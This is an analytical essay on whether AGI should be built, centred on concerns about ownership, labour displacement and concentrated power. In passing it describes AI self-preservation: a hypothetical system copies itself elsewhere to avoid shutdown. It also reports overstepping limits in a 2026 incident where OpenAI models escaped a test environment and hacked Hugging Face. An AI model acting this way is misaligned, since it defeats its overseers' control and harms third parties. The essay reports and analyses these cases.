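# Should artificial general intelligence be built? The objection from who would own it and how it would be used

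## What the objection says and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several large companies are trying to build one. The best-known argument against building AGI is that nobody could control it. Other critics object because of who would own it and how the owners would use it, and some of them conclude that nobody should build AGI even if it did exactly what its makers asked.

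The objection applies even to a machine that works, takes over tedious jobs and helps find cures for diseases, because it would work for whoever owned it. Most people have an income, and a good part of their political influence, because others need their work, taxes, votes or cooperation. Someone who owned a system that did nearly all intellectual work on command might need much less from them. The two sides disagree about whether that would follow, and whether law and politics could prevent the worst of it.

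### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ, and the difference matters in this dispute. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the wording "generally smarter than humans".

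A company could build a machine that fits the second wording and leave open what happens to anyone's job. The charter's wording settles much of that question, because if OpenAI meets its own target, it will have a product that outperforms people at most paid work. Critics can therefore point to the stated goal, and don't need to show that replacing workers is a hidden purpose or an unlucky side effect.

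The definition alone still doesn't establish that these systems would replace people. A system may outperform a person but cost more. Patients may prefer a human nurse, and the law may require a human judge. The definition also covers only "most" work, which leaves some work at which systems may not outperform people. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* claims that the human role "becomes more important" as systems improve, because people will set direction, make trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. That is consistent with the charter if the human role lies in this remaining work. It is unclear how many people that work could employ, and on what terms, since a firm may not need many people to decide what is worth doing.

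The ownership objection does not depend on superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every intellectual task. For the argument about jobs, a system no better than a competent professional would be enough if a million copies could run at once. Superintelligence raises the stakes mainly for power over other people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, suggests that superintelligence could displace whole companies and nations, whereas AGI would displace individuals.

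### Supposing that the machine obeys

The *ownership objection* is that nobody should build AGI because of who would control it and how they would use it. It differs from the *loss-of-control argument*, which is that nobody should build AGI because nobody could make it obey or care about people. Suppose a company tells its system to cut costs. If the system works out that a shutdown would interrupt the task and copies itself onto another firm's computers to avoid one, the company has lost control of it. The ownership objection is about cases where the system works as instructed and the company dismisses forty thousand people.

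Many critics hold both views, which makes it hard to tell how much weight each carries. One way to test the ownership objection is to suppose that the AI is *obedient*, meaning that it reliably does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. Any danger that remains cannot be removed by making AI better at following instructions, and if none remains, the worry was about control all along. Someone can make this supposition while believing that no current system is obedient. Aguirre, who makes both arguments, holds that many of the risks would remain even if the technical problem were solved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar distinction. They point out that human misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended" and may call for different safeguards from those that would stop a disobedient one.

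Making the machine obedient may even worsen the ownership problem. An owner has reason to go slowly if the machine might act against them. Obedience removes that reason and makes the machine more valuable to its owner.

How far it would do so depends on who controls the machine. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), writing as head of OpenAI, describes two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold the power that comes with it, and one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second and proposes to reach it by giving as many people as possible access to general AI. Critics doubt that his company can or will bring this about, but they broadly agree with it about what there is to fear.

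### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the ownership objection runs as follows.

1. AGI can replace most human work.
2. Profit, rivalry or the pursuit of power drives those who are building it.
3. Existing institutions will not restrain them.
4. The resulting harm would be large and hard to reverse.
5. So nobody should build AGI, or nobody should build it yet.

Premise 2 holds if the developers (the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models) are in a race, where each moves faster than it thinks safe because it expects rivals to do so, even if none of them is wicked. OpenAI foresaw this in its charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise is evidence for both sides,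 because it shows that a developer was willing to bind itself but did not expect ordinary commercial incentives to be enough to prevent a race.

Premise 4 depends heavily on the words "hard to reverse". Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to get it back, possibly amid material plenty. Their definition concerns humanity as a whole, but the ownership objection needs only the weaker claim that most people lose influence to a few others, which is easier to establish. They also warn that handing decisions to machines does not prove a permanent loss while people keep the right to decide and some means of replacing the arrangement, and this applies to the ownership objection too. Critics who raise it therefore need to explain why the people who lost influence could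 not regain it by voting, striking or legislating.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4 unless people can leave AGI unbuilt and going without it would do less harm than building it. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion if they think a less scrupulous government would build AGI anyway, or that too many people would die without the medical research it would make possible. Delaying AGI is easier to defend than never building it, because people who wait can still build it later, and building it may be impossible to undo. But waiting also does irreversible harm to anyone who dies of a disease that AGI would have cured.

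The main positions differ over which premises they accept. People who oppose building AGI at all accept every premise. Critics who think the pursuit of AGI does harm whether or not it succeeds do not need premise 1, and can deny that AGI is within reach. People who would build AGI only under different social arrangements accept premises 2 and 3 as true of today's owners and governments but deny that either must remain true, so they conclude only that AGI should not be built yet. Defenders of existing institutions deny premise 3. They may also deny premise 4, arguing that harm would come slowly enough for courts and legislatures to correct it, and they may doubt that AGI would replace people rather than assist them.

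OpenAI's position is harder to classify. The company states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which amounts to denying premise 2 in its own case. But Altman also writes that governments may need to consider new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains, which at least partly concedes premise 3.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so doubts about them accumulate, and an opponent has to refute only one. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 24%. But 24% is a high chance of something large and close to permanent, so a critic of building AGI can urge restraint without thinking that the argument is probably sound.

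### Some economics

*Labour* is the work people do for pay. *Capital* is what people own and use to produce things, such as machines, buildings and software. AGI would be capital that does work only people could do before.

A machine and a worker are *substitutes* when one can do the other's job, so a cheaper machine lowers demand for the worker. They are *complements* when each makes the other more useful, so a cheaper machine raises demand for the worker. An automatic assembly line is a substitute for the people who used to work on the line and a complement to the engineer who programs it. Under Premise 1, AGI differs from the assembly line because it could do the engineer's job too. When OpenAI claims that the human role grows as AI improves, it is in effect claiming that people will remain complements to AI.

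The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital and land. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and workers receive 60, a labour share of 60%. If automation doubles the income to 200 while total pay rises to 80, workers earn a third more, but the labour share falls to 40%. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. Critics also worry that a falling labour share may go with a loss of *bargaining power*, which is people's ability to obtain things because others need their work, taxes, votes or cooperation.

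Lastly, a sale can hurt people who take no part in it. When a mill sells cheap steel, the mill and its customer both gain, but the neighbours breathe the smoke. Economists call this an *external cost*, and it is a standard reason for a tax or regulation, because neither buyer nor seller has any reason to take it into account. They do not usually treat a job lost to a cheaper competitor as an external cost, since other people gain much of what the worker loses. Critics of AGI have a stronger case for external costs when they point to a higher risk of disaster or a loss of political influence, which no price reflects.

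### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The worry about ownership is much older than today's companies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union. In the letter, published as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he explained that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether to go into automatic control mechanisms. He had no doubt that a small, cheap, fast computer, connected to instruments that sensed the work and motors that acted on it, would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two if a war sped up the work. He thought the result could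 only be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up".

So he turned the company down. He also saw that his refusal would achieve little, because other people would soon have the same ideas. He told Reuther that the union could help make the machines and secure the profits for an organisation devoted to labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas, and that he would support either choice. If the union did neither, Wiener would have to look for a decent industrial firm to trust with the ideas, and he said he knew of none both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the results. Most of the positions in the present dispute already appear in this letter, as does the problem that one person's refusal does not stop others from doing the work.

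In an essay of the same year, which the journalist John Markoff later brought to light, Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if the new machines were combined with the value that the existing factory system placed on human beings.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, brought the argument to the general public and warned against "purely selfish exploitation" of the machines. In the revised edition of 1954 he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He wrote that industrialists in lumber and mining had a record of taking all the profit and leaving the public to deal with the damage, in effect an external cost. He also distinguished ownership from control. A French reviewer had imagined a machine for governing whole states. Wiener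 thought it far too crude to seize power by itself, and saw the danger as a person or group using such machines to increase their hold over everyone else.

Wiener's forecast was partly right. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But over the long run, automation does not seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much as Wiener feared. That record counts against inferring lasting mass unemployment from a new machine. It counts less against premise 1, because the displaced workers could move to jobs that no machine could do. Wiener also became less suspicious of owners' motives. By 1954 he had met managers who took the social dangers seriously, and he described himself as less pessimistic than in 1950.

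Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, also argued for a prohibition, but for different reasons. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* appeared in 1976. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. He argued that they still "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their verdicts on grounds that no human being should accept. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, explains that he based this argument on a distinction between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation,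 and choosing, which takes judgment. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review, he also thought that scientists should not pursue some kinds of research.

Weizenbaum provided a model for the ownership objection's conclusion that there may be things people can build but should not, though he didn't base his argument on profit or rivalry. He had complained in 1972 that nobody is responsible for a machine's output, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. That complaint would apply to a sentencing computer whether a trade union or a corporation owned it.

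## The case for not building AGI at all

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of particular jobs, such as sentencing criminals. Two recent works go further and argue against building a whole kind of machine. *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous technologies. *Obsolete* (2026) is a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely about what its subtitle calls the industry's "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us". Both also make the loss-of-control argument.

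### What Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI by three properties. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts independently, *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle and adapt to, and *intelligence* is how competent it is at cognitive tasks. A system can be strong in one property and weak in another. A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. A chatbot may be able to discuss almost any subject but still need someone to check its work and tell it what to do next. Full AGI would have all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

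Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining all three properties. People are so effective because they have all three, and a machine that also had them could replace people entirely. A firm can't give an accountant's whole job to a chess program, or to a chatbot that needs an accountant to supervise it. He wants governments to close what he calls "the Gates" to systems that combine the three, while letting developers keep building more limited ones.

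Aguirre's standard is higher than OpenAI's in one respect. A system that outperformed ordinary workers at most jobs could satisfy OpenAI's charter but not meet Aguirre's standard, because it could still fall short of the best people. So much of the harm to jobs might come before anyone built a system that Aguirre forbids.

The seventh chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", lists twelve social harms. Some are economic: unemployment and inequality, private companies with more power than states, and markets in which AI-run firms trade too fast for anyone to govern. Others concern what people know and believe. Convincing fakes could flood public debate until democratic institutions lost their credibility. People could also come to depend on systems that nobody understands, and machines could make or select most of the culture they consume.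 Aguirre also lists mass surveillance, self-replicating software, help for terrorists and an arms race between nations. A less familiar harm is that AGI could disrupt social systems that work only because an activity takes effort, by suddenly making that activity easy. For example, officials can read every letter sent to a public consultation as long as letters take time to write.

### Three questions about each harm

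Aguirre proposes three questions for readers to ask about each harm. Would highly capable, autonomous and general AI make the harm possible in a way or on a scale that is otherwise impossible? Does anyone benefit from things that would cause it? Do existing institutions effectively prevent it? If the answers are yes, yes and no, he thinks there is a serious problem.

Aguirre asks what happens when most workers, even if they retrain, can add no significant economic value beyond what AI provides. This would follow almost directly from the definition of AGI, provided that running the system costs less than paying a worker.

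Employers can save wages by replacing staff with AGI, and they also have to worry that a competitor will do it first. Aguirre estimates that developers could gain a significant fraction of the world's annual output of $100 trillion.

On the third, some laws reserve particular jobs for people, but unemployment insurance and retraining only help people after they have lost their jobs. Aguirre doubts that safety standards for AI would stop a company from replacing its staff, and he is probably right, since governments have rarely tried to stop firms from adopting machines that save labour. But the harm he names includes much greater inequality as well as unemployment. A government could reduce the inequality by taxing owners and paying everyone else, though this wouldn't prevent any dismissals. So the answer is no for the loss of jobs and less clear for the loss of income. Aguirre would say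 that the change would come far too fast for society to adjust.

Governments already hold more information they could use for mass surveillance than their staff can read. In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the financial crimes unit of the US Treasury. FinCEN receives roughly four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, although immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. Most of the people in those reports are protected because reading them all would take too much staff time.

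Cheap AI would remove that protection, but this probably doesn't require AGI. At half an hour a report, about a thousand full-time clerks could read all four million, and a program that only summarised documents could probably do it for less. Watching everybody would take far more labour. If one official could follow the lives of a hundred people, a country of 300 million would need three million officials, and the government would have to pay them and trust them. Aguirre has this larger case in mind, in which something "faster and cleverer" than each citizen watches that citizen individually. The answer to his first question is more plausibly yes in that case.

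Governments would gain from AGI, as would private interests that want to influence what people do. Courts and constitutions do little to restrain some governments. A developer can refuse to take part, but the government may retaliate. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the US government use them for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it and businesses that use its product from government contracts. This suggests that a developer's refusal is weak protection by itself, though it does not show that courts and legislators would fail too.

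The test is good at finding harms that nobody is well placed to stop, but it doesn't measure them. Someone applying it to farm machinery in 1900 would also have answered yes, yes and no, because tractors could replace farmworkers on a new scale, landowners would gain, and no institution would prevent it. Few people now wish that governments had kept tractors off farms. Aguirre can answer that farmworkers had decades to move and other jobs to move into, so the comparison fails if AGI could do the new jobs too. His list also omits the question of whether leaving AGI unbuilt would prevent the harm. It would probably prevent the dismissal of nearly everyone, but not the four million financial reports.

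### Harms that break no rule

Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Aguirre accepts that these safeguards may keep some dangerous help from people who would misuse it. But he objects that they do nothing about job losses, the concentration of power or the replacement of human culture, which he describes as "results of using the systems in permitted ways that profit their providers".

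Suppose an insurer asks a system to settle ten thousand claims. Each request is harmless, so a model that evaluates them one at a time would have no reason to refuse any. The harm is that the claims department is left with no work, and every other insurer soon automates its claims too. A developer could in principle train its model to refuse work that people would otherwise be paid to do, but the developer hopes to sell that work. Better versions of today's safeguards would not help, because neither the developer nor the customer would think anything had gone wrong.

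This argument is convincing for labour. It goes a little too far for surveillance, since Anthropic did forbid a use that a large customer wanted. Aguirre expects governments to get access to such systems anyway. He thinks even less of the other plan he sees, which is to release powerful systems openly and hope for the best. He thinks both plans assume that somebody else, such as a government, will deal with the consequences, while the companies fight any substantial regulation.

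### A machine that produces labour

Lovely objects to the term AGI because it directs attention to what a machine might be like, when people should be asking what it would do. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he proposes thinking of AGI as a new type of machine that "produces labor itself", whereas other machines produce goods or services.

He argues that the need for people has always limited what owners could do. Workers take a long time to raise and educate, and they need food and shelter. Owners could replace a scythe with a tractor, but the tractor still needed a driver. In economic terms, capital always needed labour as a complement. A machine that could supply labour itself would end that dependence, and an owner who wanted more workers could buy them as a factory buys electricity.

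Lovely calls this the Obsoleting Machine, and the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. He describes the project as "an inequality engine" because it spends enormous amounts of capital to put other people out of work for the benefit of shareholders. He also objects that the companies built the machine from humanity's collective labour, which they took without asking, so the people it replaces will have helped to make it.

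Lovely does not claim that the Obsoleting Machine exists. His first chapter, part of which appeared as *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, compares today's leading models to consultants whom a firm can hire only once. Each consultant can read what earlier ones left behind and do a limited amount of work before the next one takes over. The Obsoleting Machine would stay on the team indefinitely and do the whole job. Lovely thinks the difference between automating 99.9 percent of a process and automating all of it can be vast, because the last part still needs a person. Even if the full machine were built, some people would keep their livelihoods because customers prefer a human or the law protects the job.

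He also declines to say when or how anyone will build it. If present methods fail, he expects the companies to use their now much larger resources to find others. That is a guess about investors, who might not pay for another method after losing a great deal of money on the first.

A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, names Lovely among the prophets who set machines against humans, and calls the contrast misleading because AI's future will depend on the uses that people design. Lovely could agree with most of this. He objects that a tiny group is designing those uses and that its members have announced their goals. Hoover's "we are still driving the story" is true of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't identify which people decide how AI will be used.

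### Why Lovely gave up on a pause button

Researchers use the word *alignment* for getting AI to do what people want. Lovely thinks this covers only part of the problem and offers a wider scheme, which he calls the Alignment Polycrisis. Two of its four layers are the technical layer, which is getting machines to do what someone wants, and the normative layer, which is wanting the right things.

The economic layer comes from competition. Lovely expects unregulated companies to do only as much alignment as helps them compete. Customers will pay for a system that does as they ask, so competition may produce systems that largely obey the customer. But it gives companies no reason to protect the workers a customer dismisses, because those workers are not party to the sale.

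The geopolitical fear is that a foreign adversary will build AGI first. Lovely thinks people in industry and government often invoke this fear cynically, and that the fear itself brings about the race. He concludes that solving alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with the Obsoleting Project. It is not sufficient because obedient machines would still serve their owners. It is not necessary, presumably because nothing needs aligning if AGI is never built.

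For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely made a milder recommendation, that governments "build a pause button" by developing the technical and political means to halt AI development if they later decided to. Even someone who saw no danger yet could support that. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort along these lines. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely welcomed the statement and explained why he no longer thought it was enough.

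One reason he gives is that the button was attractive mainly because nobody could object to it. He had wanted to avoid looking naive, and came to think this had kept him from being serious. Another, better reason is that he could not see what it would mean to align machines that replace all labour "in a world ruled by despots and their imitators". A pause makes sense if engineers can use it to fix a fault before resuming work. But if the machine does harm by working as its owners intend, engineers have no fault to fix, and a pause only postpones the harm unless ownership or politics changes in the meantime.

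Lovely also reports that the pause button began to feel ridiculous once he had renamed the industry the Obsoleting Project, since nobody would propose to "maybe, eventually" pause such a thing. But the new name adds no evidence, so it gives a reader who thinks AI will mostly assist people no new reason to stop the project. Stopping and being able to pause are also closer than he makes them sound, because governments would need much the same means of checking on one another for either. The two policies would differ in when governments used those means and what would justify starting again.

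Researching the Nuclear Freeze, the 1980s American campaign against nuclear weapons, convinced him that stopping was achievable. He now sits on the board of Irreplaceable, a non-profit organising a national walkout to "Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026, so he is taking part in this dispute as well as reporting on it.

### If the machines obeyed

Lovely separates his two arguments in *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, where he expects the present course to lead to "dystopia or doom", depending on whether the machines do as they are told. Doom is the loss-of-control argument, which includes the technical layer of the Polycrisis and the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Lovely calls the incident a "massive, blaring warning shot" but then says, in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something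 We Should Already Know*, that nobody needed a warning to know that the race to replace people should stop. He also argues that the race is "democratically illegitimate" because its effects would be irreversible and reach the whole species, so everyone should have a say in whether it goes on. That argument would apply even if the machines were perfectly obedient, and so would his case about labour and inequality.

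Aguirre's case is harder to divide. Most of his twelve harms need only a system that does what some company, government or criminal asks. His argument about war also holds if AGI is obedient, and obedience may even strengthen it. An AGI that obeyed one government would threaten that government's rivals, who would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. But his claim that superintelligence would replace humanity mostly depends on people being unable to control it.

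In a case between these two, people give control away. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive's own system gives good advice so consistently that eventually the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". The system has never disobeyed, so this isn't a failure of control in the engineer's sense. It isn't quite the ownership objection either, because the owner is no longer in charge.

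Aguirre's conclusion is weaker if people can keep control of AGI. He allows that humanity might adapt to lost jobs and concentrated power if it had much more time, so these harms are better reasons to delay AGI than to refuse it for good. In his account, the harm is permanent largely because nobody can overrule the machines. Lovely relies less on loss of control, because he thinks an economy that no longer needs people is bad enough.

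Some readers go further than either argument and object to AGI itself, whoever owns it. Lovely (2026), in *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!*, reprints a review in which the reviewer argues that AGI's effect would be "existential" even under some sort of social control, because the machine would be more intelligent than any human, and probably more intelligent than all humans together.

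Neither Lovely nor Aguirre refuses unconditionally, but for now their conditions amount to a refusal. Lovely says that nobody should pursue such machines without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". Aguirre allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, provided that it decides as a whole and has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. He also thinks no existing institution could house the project without provoking an attack.

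### Tools in place of AGI

Aguirre wants developers to build *tool AI*, meaning AI that extends what people can do and stays under meaningful human control. A tool can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and its makers keep it as controllable as its power requires. He expects such tools to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education, and he would let developers combine them into larger systems that people oversee. He claims that tools could provide whatever good technologies people hope to get from AGI. How much people would lose by refusing AGI depends heavily on whether he is right.

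To keep developers on the right side of the line he proposes four measures:

- Developers would measure and report the compute, or computing power, that they use to train and run their models.
- Governments would set hard caps on it. A cap on training would limit how powerful a system could become, and a cap on operation would limit how fast it could work.
- Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm whether or not they had been careless. More limited systems would have a safe harbour, or exemption.
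- Developers of the most capable systems would have to guarantee that they were safe and controllable before building them, and lighter rules would apply to the rest.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce all this through the specialised chips, because few companies make them. He also wants public and non-profit developers, and ways to spread the gains.

Lovely does not object to the technology either. He calls his position *AI reform* and thinks deep learning, the method behind today's models, is incredible but is "being pointed at the wrong things by the wrong people for the wrong reasons". He differs from sceptics who dismiss the technology and from safety researchers who look only for technical solutions.

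### Would the line hold?

The main objection to tool AI is that customers will want to remove the person supervising it to save money. Suppose a system costs $5 an hour to run and the person who checks its work costs $40 an hour. An hour's work costs $45 with one checker per system, $9 with one checker for every ten systems, and $5 with no checker. A developer who sells only the closely supervised version will lose customers to one who sells versions with less supervision or none.

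Aguirre himself supplies much of this objection. He predicts that competition will force companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions. That pressure would act on the users of tools as well. Developers have behaved as if autonomy would sell. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind other abilities but that the major companies were devoting vast resources to it. By July 2026 OpenAI's models could carry out the attack on Hugging Face, which took more than 17,000 actions, without a person directing it.

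The reply is that Aguirre never expected the market to prevent AGI, which is why he wants laws. Liability would raise the price of unsupervised systems. In the example, removing the last checker saves only $4 an hour, so keeping one checker for every ten systems would be cheaper if the developer of the unsupervised version expected to pay more than $4 an hour for harm. Customers could still buy autonomy in narrow products, such as self-driving cars, because the rules would be strictest for systems that combine autonomy with generality and intelligence.

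This answer is reasonable for accidents but weaker for unemployment, since courts do not normally make the seller of a machine compensate the workers it replaces. Only the caps and the rules on what developers may build would affect unemployment.

Customers may also add autonomy after they buy a system. A customer could turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a program that feeds a general model's answers back to it and lets it operate other software. A regulator would then have to watch how people use models as well as how developers build them. A cap on the compute for running models would help, but only roughly. If a rule required a person to approve each decision, Aguirre's executive could comply by clicking "yes, go ahead" all day. A law can draw a line through a matter of degree, as speed limits do, and still hold back most people even if some cross it. But police can measure a car's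 speed, and no similar measurement shows whether a person understands what they are approving.

Even if the line between supervised tools and unsupervised systems held, supervised tools could still cause much of the harm. Going from one checker per system to one for every ten would eliminate nine in ten checking jobs unless demand for the work grew about tenfold, yet every system would still be supervised. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of Lovely's book, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give difficult problems to Claude. When he does, it solves them within minutes. He is still in charge of the tool, but he feels that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority and that anyone could replace him.

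Aguirre concedes that tool AI would be highly disruptive, but he thinks governments could manage its risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. Lovely's remark about the last 0.1 percent partly supports him, because an employer who still needs some people to finish the job has to bargain with them. How much that protects everyone else depends on how many people employers need for the part AI cannot do, and a ban on AGI would not set that number.

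## The case that the pursuit of AGI does harm whether or not it succeeds

Aguirre and Lovely want to stop AGI because they think somebody may well build it. Other critics doubt that anyone can, or think the term is too vague to describe something that could be built. They still want the companies to stop trying, because they think the attempt is already doing harm.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the power of large technology companies, argues in its report *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry's course would disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". One of its examples is New York City's MyCity project, which cost taxpayers millions of dollars and, in the institute's judgment, gave the public no tangible benefit.

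### Is there a goal at all?

Some critics think AGI is incoherent. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". Others find the definitions too loose. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that researchers disagree over whether test scores, internal workings or economic impact should define AGI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that companies choose whichever definition suits their business, and cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of ability, because a system could do every accountant's job and still earn little if competitors sold the same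 service cheaply.

These are good reasons to define AGI, but they don't show that the term is meaningless. A product with a thousand unrelated skills would put an accountant out of work as surely as one with a single general mind.

The doubt about whether anyone can reach AGI is more serious. Roitblat (2025) argues that current models succeed because people have already done most of the work by structuring the problem, designing the model and supplying its training data, which leaves only simple computations for the machine. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, cites a March 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But someone could agree with them and still expect AGI to come from a different approach.

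### A product without a scope

The best argument in this group doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper in the journal First Monday (2024). They argue in the abstract that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that nobody can appropriately test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety.

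To test a product, engineers need to know what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it. A company that makes software for reading chest X-rays can specify the diseases, the scanners and the patients, count how many tumours the software misses, and warn hospitals not to use it on children if it does badly with them. A company that sells a system for doing everything can't specify its uses in this way, so it can't say which uses it has tested or which uses customers should avoid.

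In a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) adds that the training datasets are so large that developers are less likely to document or understand them. She also makes clear that Gebru and Torres are talking about products already on sale. They argue that the attempt to build AGI has produced current systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe", although none of them is AGI.

One objection is that people are general too. Examiners test doctors for the job rather than on everything they might do, and the hospital limits their duties. A hospital could likewise test a general AI model on X-rays and use it for nothing else. The customer would then set the scope that the developer didn't.

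This works for a hospital that has staff to run the test, but it doesn't help someone at home who asks the same model about a lump, because nobody has tested the model for that. Such a test is also less reassuring when a system can act by itself. In the Hugging Face attack, the task OpenAI had set its models did not limit what they did. Gebru and Torres seem to be right that no developer can certify a general system as safe for every use it is sold for, though they go too far if they mean that no useful test of one is possible.

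Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, agrees that AGI is hard to evaluate because the goal is so broad. He proposes keeping the goal and improving the tests by measuring how robustly systems carry out tasks, instead of inventing puzzles from intuitions about intelligence. Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". This is stricter than Aguirre's proposal for tool AI, which could allow a supervised chatbot that discusses almost anything. Gebru and Torres would object that such a chatbot has no defined use.

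### The ideologies behind the goal

Gebru and Torres consider AGI a poor engineering goal, and they attribute its popularity to seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and traces it to twentieth-century eugenicists, who hoped to improve the population by influencing who had children. Some of them later imagined a superior species that would succeed humanity. Gebru says she found a direct link to AGI in the work of Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on the subject and wanted to create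 "transhuman AGI".

Jaiswal also reports their claim that billionaires who share this outlook have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and that much of the funding for AGI research follows from it. The money and personal connections are decent evidence that these movements helped make AGI a goal, but much weaker evidence that eugenics explains what the companies do now. The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is harmful. For example, Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statisticians the idea of correlation, which people with no sympathy for eugenics use every day.

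The bundle also includes people who want AGI stopped, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that developers should "shut it all down". Torres replies that the two sides imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over the odds that AGI will kill everyone first. If so, the shared ideology can't explain why one side builds AGI and the other campaigns against it. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, and a company that hopes to make $100 billion has reason enough to build it without them.

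### How talk of inevitable AGI helps its builders

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the motive is mostly profit. His December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Investors believe them and fund it, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. The prediction then looks better supported, but only because people acted on it.

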